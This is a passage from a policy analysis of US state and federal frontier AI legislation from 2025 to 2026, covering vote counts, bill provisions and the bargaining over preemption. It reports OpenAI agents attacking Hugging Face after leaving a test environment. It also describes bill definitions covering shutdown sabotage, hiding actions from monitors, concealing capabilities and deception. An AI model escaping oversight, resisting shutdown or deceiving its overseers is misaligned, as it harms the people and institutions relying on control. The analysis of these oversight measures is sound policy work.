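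Blackburn, with Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins of Maine, then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 early on July 1.

### Why 99–1 overstates the agreement

All the Democrats and 52 of the 53 Republicans voted for the amendment, a party difference of about 2 points. The vote is weak evidence that state AI laws are one of the least partisan subjects in Congress, because the 99 senators in favor included Cruz, who had led the push to restrict those laws.

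By then the deal had collapsed and Cruz expected to lose. He backed Blackburn's amendment and conceded that many senators would rather not have voted on the subject (*Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*). A Republican who favored the moratorium could gain nothing by voting for it at that point, and an opponent could later accuse her of siding with technology companies against children. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only no vote, but he opposed the wider budget bill (Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*), so he may not have been defending the moratorium.

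Cruz also claimed that his compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck to it. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was roughly right, about half the Senate had been ready to suspend many state AI laws for five years only hours before nearly everyone voted to protect them. The Senate was probably split almost evenly on the issue, with a handful of Republicans deciding the outcome.

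Opponents of the moratorium also disagreed about what should come next. Cantwell, like Blackburn, wanted a federal framework. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she said the vote would let senators work together on a framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" in AI. Greene wanted states to keep their power over AI whatever Congress did.

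### Who joined, and for what reason?

| Who opposed the moratorium | Main reason they gave |
|---|---|
| 17 Republican governors | States' powers; laws on likeness, explicit images and consumer protection |
| 260 state legislators from both parties | Freedom to debate AI and respond to new problems |
| Marsha Blackburn | Children, creative artists and conservatives |
| Maria Cantwell | State laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars |
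| Marjorie Taylor Greene | States' rights |
| Steve Bannon | Technology companies escaping regulation for a decade |
| Angela Paxton, Texas state senator | A new Texas law protecting children |
| Parents whose children had died | Online harms to children |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network | Room for AI safeguards, including on catastrophic risk |

Unions, civil rights groups, faith-based organizations and state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium, according to Hendrix. In the table, only the two advocacy groups in the last row gave reasons that depend on the risk that AI could help build a pathogen or escape its operators.

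Catastrophic risk therefore played little part in the public case, and the vote would probably have gone the same way without it. It may have mattered more in private. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had warned a House committee about incurable viruses six days earlier, was following the fight closely. Hawley is harder to classify. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Woolf that Hawley was among the first lawmakers to want to "burn this proposal to the ground," but did not say why.

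Most of the coalition cared about laws on deepfakes and chatbots, but defeating the moratorium also mattered to people worried about catastrophe. A moratorium would have blocked those laws as well as New York's frontier AI bill, which the legislature had passed in June, and California's SB 53, which was still moving through committees.

### The defense bill and Trump's order

Congress was again considering the moratorium by September 2025, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). In November the White House campaigned to add similar language to another must-pass bill, the annual defense authorization.

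Much of the summer's coalition reassembled. Raga Justin of Bloomberg Government reported objections from three Republican governors: Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida, who had not signed the June letter. House Democrats also wrote to congressional leaders to oppose both the defense bill language and a draft executive order with the same aim (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Congress left the provision out of the bill.

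Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. He wrote that "excessive State regulation thwarts this imperative," meaning companies' freedom to innovate (KUER (2026)). Only Congress can preempt state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists the arguments the task force's lawyers could use.

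They could argue that a state law interferes with commerce among the states, which the Constitution leaves largely to Congress, or that existing federal regulations already override it. They could also argue that a law violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to change what their models say or to disclose information. The disclosure argument most directly threatens laws on catastrophic risk, since most of them work by making developers publish safety plans and report incidents. States can reply that governments have long required companies to disclose facts about dangerous products.

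Trump also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws his officials judged too burdensome, much as Cruz had proposed in June. Even if the task force never wins a case, state legislators may drop bills to avoid a lawsuit or keep a grant.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, tried to reassure conservatives by pointing to the order's exemption for child safety. But the exemption applied only to the federal legislation that Trump asked his advisers to draft, so it did not stop the administration from opposing state bills that mentioned children.

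In 2026 the White House followed with a legislative framework urging Congress to preempt state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* doubted that a broad bill would pass even in a Republican Congress, because some Republicans care about state authority, children's safety and fraud. It predicted that Democrats would want strong federal protections in exchange. Preemption was also at issue in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI.

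### SB 1047 and the Democrats who opposed it

California had earlier tried to regulate frontier AI much more strictly. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, so small companies would have been exempt.

The bill addressed what Wiener called critical harms. These included mass casualties from biological or other weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, and comparable harm from a model acting, with little human oversight, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Biological misuse and loss of control were therefore both central to the bill. Legislative staff opened their analysis by quoting AI company employees who warned of "loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human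 extinction" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024)).

Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely, according to Plural Policy's summary of the bill. Independent auditors would check its compliance every year, and the developer would have to report safety incidents to the state. Companies that rent out computing power would have to find out whether large customers planned to train a covered model. Employees who reported dangers would have legal protection, and the attorney general could sue companies that broke the rules.

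The most contested provision was a ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm. A company would have to judge that risk before release, and a court might later disagree. The ban was especially difficult for developers of open-weight models because it also covered modified versions. If someone else removed a published model's safeguards, the company might have to show that it had taken enough care to prevent this. Meta argued that the bill would "break from the state's long tradition of fostering open-source innovation" (CalMatters (2024)).

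Wiener replied that he was only putting into law the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden and other leaders. He called his approach a "light touch," according to Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in support of the bill.

The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) reports that Wiener weakened it on August 15 in response to advice from industry, removing a proposed state agency for frontier models and the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16, but opposition in the Senate had grown, and the second vote there was 30–9. Republicans held nine of the Senate's 40 seats, so the nine votes against fit a party-line vote.

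Outside the legislature, however, people did not divide by party. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed. Zoe Lofgren objected that it concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected harms that AI was already causing, such as deepfakes and discrimination. She, Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo and five other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto it. Eshoo had sponsored a bill to require DNA synthesis screening, so she was willing to regulate to prevent a biological attack, but she did not want California to do it by regulating AI developers.

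Several of these Democrats represented districts in or near Silicon Valley, and members of Congress often prefer federal rules on technology. Either fact could help explain their opposition, but their stated arguments also had some merit. Standards for testing frontier models barely existed in 2024, and a duty to prevent "unreasonable" risk is hard to follow without an agreed way to measure it.

Elon Musk, by then a Trump supporter, backed the bill, although his AI company would have had to comply. After the August amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and asked for federal rules instead. The bill divided Democrats, Trump's donors, and AI companies that had all publicly discussed catastrophic risk.

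Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His point about smaller models is stronger for biological misuse than for loss of control. A specialized biological design tool may need far less computing power than a chatbot, while researchers mostly associate loss of control with the most capable general-purpose models.

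### SB 53 replaced prohibitions with disclosure

Newsom then convened a working group of experts to propose a framework, and Wiener used their work in writing SB 53 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025)). The new bill still focused on catastrophe but dropped the duties that had caused the most trouble. Developers do not have to prove they can shut a model down, and the state cannot block a model's release on the grounds that it poses an unreasonable risk.

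California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send that office summaries of any risks from models it uses internally (CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025)). These incidents include certain deaths and injuries, loss of control, and deceptive behavior by a model outside testing, according to PolicyRisk's *SB 53*. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report dangers.

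Wiener made further concessions in the final weeks. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections (California Legislature). The smallest companies that the main duties cover have $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine would be 0.2% of their revenue.

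The California legislature also barred cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The reasoning resembles Cruz's argument about conflicting rules, but California replaced local rules with a state law, whereas Cruz had no federal law to offer.

The California Senate's unanimous vote for SB 53 in May 2025 is no evidence that Republicans supported the law Newsom signed on September 29. All ten Republican senators joined the 37–0 vote (California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025)), but the May version dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the duty to publish safety plans in July, and the Senate approved the amended bill 29–8 in September (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)). Only three senators had missed the May vote, so at least five of the eight opponents had voted yes then.

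### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its Assembly sponsor was Alex Bores, who later lost his race for Congress. The version legislators approved, like SB 1047, would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which made it stricter than SB 53 in an important respect.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought New York's bill close to California's law, and she signed it in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. The German Marshall Fund, a research organization on US-European relations, calls the two laws almost identical, differing only in whom they cover, how the states enforce them and how they protect whistleblowers.

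Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Large developers must publish safety plans and hire independent auditors to check their compliance each year, and no other state had required such audits (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026)). Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins (2026)).

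The bill's sponsors made changes to satisfy Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the Secure AI Project, among others. According to Rewind 93.5, the amendments specify who is qualified to conduct an audit, what it should include and how auditors must protect company secrets. The sponsors also clarified that private citizens cannot sue under the law.

The table compares the four bills. The party differences for the California votes and the Illinois Senate are estimates that assume every no vote came from a Republican, so the true differences would be smaller if some Democrats voted no. The New York figures are based on a count by party that Zvi Mowshowitz published when the bill passed.

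| Bill | Harms covered | Main duties | Final votes | Party difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties from weapons, major cyberattacks, comparable crimes by a poorly supervised model | Shutdown ability, safety protocol, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Assembly 48–16; Senate 30–9 | Assembly about 90–100; Senate 100 |
| SB 53, California (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons help, loss of control and similar causes | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Assembly 59–7; Senate 29–8 | Assembly 64; Senate 80–100 |
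| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Close to SB 53 after amendment | Published framework, incident reports | Assembly 119–22 (Democrats 95–0, Republicans 24–22); Senate 58–1 (Democrats 37–1, Republicans 21–0) | Assembly 48; Senate 3 |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Similar to SB 53 | SB 53's main duties plus annual independent audits | House 110–0; Senate 52–5 | House 0; Senate 26–29 |

The estimate for the California Assembly vote on SB 53 uses FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which lists 55 Democrats and four Republicans as voting yes. With seven Republicans opposed, 36% of the Republicans who voted would have supported the bill. The Illinois totals come from Broadband Breakfast (2026).

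Dislike of strict rules does not fully explain how Republicans voted, because the party gap was not consistently widest on the strictest bills. SB 1047 fits that explanation, but Illinois requires audits that California does not, and every Illinois House Republican who voted supported the bill. All 21 Republicans who voted in the New York Senate supported a version of their state's bill that was tougher than SB 53.

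Negotiation may explain some of this, since the Illinois sponsors changed the bill to meet Republican objections. Timing may matter too, since Illinois voted in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when even the White House was considering a testing program. Republicans are also in the minority in all three states. A minority legislator who knows a bill will pass can vote for it with little consequence, or against it to make a point, so her vote doesn't show how she would vote if her party controlled the chamber.

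Still, these votes are better evidence of legislators' views on the two risks than the 99–1 vote in Congress. The bills are mainly meant to prevent catastrophe, and their definitions include weapons and loss of control. A legislator could have supported them for the whistleblower protections alone, but is unlikely to have thought they were about data centers or deepfakes.

### Utah as a test of Republican states

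Republicans control Utah's legislature and governorship, so they could have passed a similar law without Democratic votes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish risk assessments and child protection plans, and to report safety incidents to the state's AI office. It also included penalties of up to $3 million and protections for whistleblowers, according to Deseret News (2026). A committee voted unanimously to advance it (PYMNTS).

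On February 12 the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, a one-sentence memo calling HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" (White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026)). White House officials had already talked to Fiefia several times over two weeks, urging him to drop the bill, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They proposed no changes that would make it acceptable. The bill's Senate sponsor, Republican Michael McKell, told reporters that the White House had national security concerns, but did not explain them when asked.

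The House never held a final vote. It set the bill aside on February 5, a week before the memo, according to the bill's history in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) instead reported that the memo came days before the House set the bill aside. Given the dates in the bill's history, the memo cannot have caused that delay. The earlier conversations might have, and the memo may have kept leaders from reviving the bill.

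Utah's Republican leaders also gave their own reasons. House Speaker Mike Schultz said the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" and that lawmakers needed more time. Cullimore said it departed from Utah's usual approach of regulating particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. IBM made much the same argument to Congress in 2023. This position is reasonable for someone who doubts that officials can judge a general-purpose model, but it does not cover a system that causes harm before anyone has put it to a particular use, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

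The White House's decision was harder to reconcile with its own promises. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking a compromise with conservatives, who had understood that the administration would leave child safety laws alone. Fiefia's bill required child protection plans, but its core resembled SB 53, which Sacks had criticized for adding to a patchwork of state rules. If several Republican states copied California, the administration would find it harder to present such laws as the work of Democratic states.

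Fiefia and his supporters relied heavily on arguments about children's safety. In the floor debate he told the story of Adam, a teenager who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life, and argued that the company had rushed its product to market. Families whose children had died or been harmed after using AI-driven platforms wrote to leaders asking them to revive the bill. One of the letter's organizers, Jennie DeSerio, had lost her son after TikTok showed him videos about suicide, a harm that a law on frontier models would not have prevented.

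Meanwhile, narrower bills advanced with the leadership's support. One of them, Fiefia's HB 438, would prohibit chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm and require them to refer suicidal users to crisis services. By early March it had passed the House and was moving through the Senate. Governor Cox had twice opposed federal limits on state AI laws, and Utah's Republicans were thus willing to defy the industry to protect children, but not the White House over a frontier AI bill that some of them already disliked.

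Republicans have also sponsored such bills. The German Marshall Fund counted nine similar state bills on developers' safety practices, four from Democrats, four from Republicans and one with sponsors from both parties. The nine appear to include the California and New York laws, both of which Democrats wrote. If so, Republicans introduced four of the seven bills in other states, and Democrats introduced two. But all three states that had enacted such laws by July 2026 had Democratic governors and legislatures, and a Republican president's disapproval does little harm to a bill's sponsor there.

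## How far have the two parties got towards a federal law?

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, but members of both parties had sponsored three bills that would put binding duties on developers of frontier AI. All three deal with loss of control, but only one lists help with biological weapons among the harms developers would have to guard against. That bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also override the laws on catastrophic risk that California, New York and Illinois had passed. Neither the full House nor the full Senate had voted on any of the three.

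### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing program

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025, the day Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Developers would have to take part and give officials whatever they asked for, including code, training data and model weights (the numerical values a model acquires in training). Nobody could release a covered system without complying.

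A developer would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them. If the tests showed that a model hid its abilities from its operators, the department would tell the company and recommend ways to contain the model, but the company could still release it. Hawley and Blumenthal intended the results to help Congress write permanent rules, and the department would have to propose some within 360 days. Its options for managing superintelligence could include "potential nationalization," an unusual idea for a Republican to sponsor. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

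The senators defined loss of control so broadly that it includes any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction." A chatbot that wrote 600 words when asked for 300 would technically qualify. They defined the weapons risk more narrowly. Testers would estimate the risk of "weaponization" by foreign adversaries, foreign terrorist organizations or other adversaries of the US government, which covers a hostile state's pathogen program but perhaps not a lone American with a grudge. The list of harms also includes damage to civil liberties, competition and "healthy labor markets," so a senator who cares only about jobs would have a reason to vote for the bill.

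The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs. The Lobby News' *S. 2938* also lists a hearing in the Homeland Security Committee, but no committee approval. According to the table of contents from her office, Marsha Blackburn's 2026 AI draft includes a title that uses the same name for the program, so at least one other Republican senator has taken up the idea.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

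On July 23, 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a U.S. House bill more directly concerned with loss of control. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to be able to stop its AI system from running, cut off particular users, or shut the system down completely. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

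Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident." The term includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to restrict or shut down the system. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order.

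Lieu defended the bill by pointing to the export controls that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June. Officials had feared catastrophic cyberattacks, and he argued that they had to improvise with a trade power "never designed for AI emergencies." The bill would also limit officials' discretion, so this argument could appeal to people who distrust government as well as to those who fear AI.

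The bill would do little about biological misuse. If someone made a virus with a model's help, officials would have to decide whether that help was "unintended" conduct by the model. The bill otherwise mentions biological capabilities only as one of the factors officials would weigh when deciding which companies to cover. A shutdown order also couldn't disable copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

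### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu and Moran's bill. It is the most detailed of the three bills. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, so it covers both biological misuse and loss of control.

Duties increase with the size of the developer, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed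 independent verification organization.

An auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. A verification organization would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines good enough as making a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and magnitude of each. In simplified form:

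**Probability of benefits × their size > probability of catastrophe × its size**

A model might be almost certain to produce $200 billion in benefits, while a pandemic started with its help would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of that pandemic is 1%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes, but at 3% the loss rises to $300 billion and the model fails. These figures are invented, but the outcome depends on a probability that nobody can currently measure that precisely. Human extinction would be even harder to include in the calculation. Supporters can answer that regulators of medicines and dams also weigh benefits against uncertain risks, and that a rule against any risk at all would stop AI development altogether.

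The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That limit would protect developers from the kind of improvisation Lieu complained about, although an official could still act for a different stated reason.

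| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats |
| Loss of control | Covered | Main subject | Covered |
| Biological misuse | Only as weaponization by an adversary | Marginal | Covered by name |
| Main duty | Take part in federal tests | Be able to shut the system down | Safety framework, audits, independent verification |
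| Fines | At least $1 million a day | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an order |
| State laws | Left alone | Left alone, except on access to records | Overrides rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Status in early December 2026 | In committee | In committee | In committee, with a revision under way |

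The bills also differ in how easily officials could update them. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better training methods produced a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it. Under Hawley's bill, the Energy Department could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Lieu and Moran would have officials revise the definitions every year, which is more flexible but gives the agency more power to decide whom it regulates.

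OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The Kill Switch Act would exclude behavior during "red-teaming or other structured testing," so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report under the bill. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The FRONTIER Act has no such exception for loss of control, so it would have covered the attack more clearly.

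### How events changed the agenda

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 brought catastrophic risk into a discussion that was still mostly about other subjects. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on April 16, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he also wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an Associated Press story republished by Rep. Dave Min's office, also describes members' other concerns. One Republican asked about fake pornography, and another feared that AI might refuse to let the military use lethal force. A Democrat brought up energy use and the war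 with Iran.

On May 13, 35 members of Congress signed a joint letter, which carries much less political risk for a member than a vote. The July attack on Hugging Face had a more visible effect because sponsors already had bills they could use it to promote. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that Lieu and Moran's bill came days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. But the bill's published text is dated July 13, before that disclosure, so the attack did not inspire it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had been working on their bill since at least the spring.

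*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes members of both parties. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that very week, and called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire." A month earlier, Houchin had defended the draft mainly as a way to avoid falling behind China through a patchwork of state laws. The incident gave supporters an example to cite and gave Houchin an argument based on loss of control.

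Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew in members of Congress who had not been involved before. Rozen found the reaction broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company employees. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the committee that allocates federal spending, called for new rules, as did two possible presidential candidates, Chris Murphy of Connecticut and Mark Kelly of Arizona. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, demanded action within days. But one senior Democrat on a committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and thought that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them.

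A researcher's resignation is weaker evidence about AI than an attack, because it shows what one informed person believes rather than what a system has done. The resignation had more political effect, perhaps because anyone could understand it without knowing what a test environment is. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, distinguished between the two kinds of evidence, writing that recent incidents had made the concern more than theoretical but that Congress should not assume every prediction would come true.

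Ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, wrote to congressional leaders in mid-September asking them to take up AI legislation immediately. Don Beyer of Virginia led the letter, and the Republicans who signed were Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike* reports that the signers based their case on the Hugging Face attack and threats to critical infrastructure. Days earlier, House speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology to write rules for it, and that any regulation had to be a partnership with them.

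Johnson is probably right that few members could write a technical safety standard. But the three bills would leave most technical questions to agencies or outside specialists, so his objection applies better to a detailed code than to any of them. He also controlled the House calendar, which had four working days left before the election when Solender wrote. The AI-related bill he planned to bring to the floor concerned data centers. Some Democrats asked him to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

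Meanwhile, members of Congress used powers that don't require a new law. Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the attack, called the company's conduct "reckless," and asked for answers to 16 questions by October 1. House Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The companies can refuse, but from January the same Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas.

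### The Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune talks

The best chance of a law before the midterms was probably in the Senate. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working on a bill with Cruz and John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader. Cruz could have moved it through his committee, and Thune could have brought it to the floor. None of the other bipartisan bills had secured either step.

People with knowledge of the talks told the news outlet Semafor on September 10 that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive and that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week (relayed in LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The resignation may have added urgency, but it can't have started the talks, because Thune told Reuters in late July, about six weeks earlier, that he had been working on the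 legislation "for quite a while."

The senators described the bill as addressing weapons more than loss of control. According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, it would have addressed catastrophic risks from nuclear or biological threats that AI makes possible, and developers would have worked with government experts to test their models. Coxon warned about AI systems that their makers cannot control. Government testing could have covered that danger too, but a Republican could support a bill against weapons without accepting a prediction that Trump was calling a hoax.

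The bill apparently never appeared. On November 20, Cruz told the Associated Press that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress," as WFTV reported. Little time was left after September 10, and members disagreed about how far any limits should go. Trump's position may also have mattered. On September 14, in the week when the senators might have introduced their bill, he declared that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Thune would have had to ask Republican senators to contradict Trump seven weeks before an election.

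Chuck Schumer will replace Thune as majority leader in January and take control of the floor, and Cruz will lose his committee chair. Democrats will need these Republicans' votes, but will no longer need their permission to hold a hearing or schedule a debate. Cruz's remark that he wants a federal agreement on catastrophic risk is still useful evidence. He led the 2025 attempt to suspend state AI laws, and he repeated the remark after his party had lost and the September alarm had passed.

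### A bargain over state law

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan, Obernolte and the four other sponsors published in June 2026. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, a basis in law and $100 million a year for three years. It would also have required large frontier developers to report serious safety incidents.

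In return, the draft would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that development meant what a developer does before releasing a model, so most chatbot laws would have survived but the laws on frontier models might not have. CQ Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp wrote that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption. The Foundation for American Innovation also describes substantial criticism of this part of the draft.

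In July, Trahan and Obernolte limited preemption to three kinds of state rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI and added the audits, the verification organizations and the emergency power. Under the new terms, state attorneys general could choose to receive companies' reports and to sue companies that broke the federal rules.

Each side could claim a gain. Obernolte got "clear rules of the road" for developers and a single national standard, and Franklin stressed that startups would avoid most of the duties. Trahan got a Republican co-author to agree to binding oversight of the largest companies while Republicans controlled Congress. Subramanyam admitted that the bill was "not perfect," but said Democrats needed one that could pass that Congress and become law.

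The July compromise could have split the coalition that protected state laws in 2025. It would preserve the state laws that most of the coalition had wanted to defend, which cover children, how people use AI, and matters that apply to every business. But it would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the state laws most concerned with biological misuse and loss of control. Governors who had opposed the moratorium to protect children would have had less reason to object, while AI safety advocates would have had to decide whether the federal duties were worth more than the state ones.

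On paper, the federal rules were stronger than state law in several respects. They would allow a model to be suspended nationwide, which no state could do, and would require audits, which SB 53 doesn't. But they would depend heavily on who ran the Commerce Department. Its secretary would appoint the official who writes the rules, licenses the verification organizations and can raise the thresholds. An administration that disliked the law could license lenient organizations, and states would no longer have their own audit rules to fall back on. State attorneys general could sue under the federal law, but only to enforce standards set by federal officials.

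In November, Politico reported that Trahan was revising the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes her proposals.

| Version | State laws it would override | Main duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 draft | All rules specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Large developers report serious incidents |
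| July 2026 bill | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits, verification and incident reports | Frameworks, audits, verification, incident reports, emergency orders |
| Trahan's November revision, as reported | Only laws less strict than the federal one | The July duties, with wider incident reporting and audits of recursive self-improvement |

Of the three reported changes, the addition of recursive self-improvement is most clearly about loss of control. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The addition responds to a warning that became much more prominent after July. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September partly because it feared that AI could speed up its own development.

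The change on preemption has more to do with bargaining power. Trahan needed Republican support to move any bill while Republicans ran the House, but with a Democratic majority from January she no longer needs it. The National Law Review notes that Democratic proposals now generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed, so barring stricter state rules would have put her at odds with much of her party. States had also done more since July. Newsom signed SB 813, under which a California agency will designate independent verification organizations for frontier models by 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably have overridden that law before it took effect.

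Obernolte would lose most of what he had gained if the federal law were only a floor, because he could no longer promise developers a single standard. His objection is reasonable even to someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously, because two sets of auditors checking similar documents may add more cost than safety. Trahan's supporters can answer that a company able to spend $10 billion on AI can afford to comply with California's rules.

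Obernolte may still accept a different compromise. He signed the September letter demanding urgent action, and the reports say only that he had not yet agreed. Trahan may also expect to soften her offer in the Senate, where Republican votes still matter.

### A new caucus and a disputed committee

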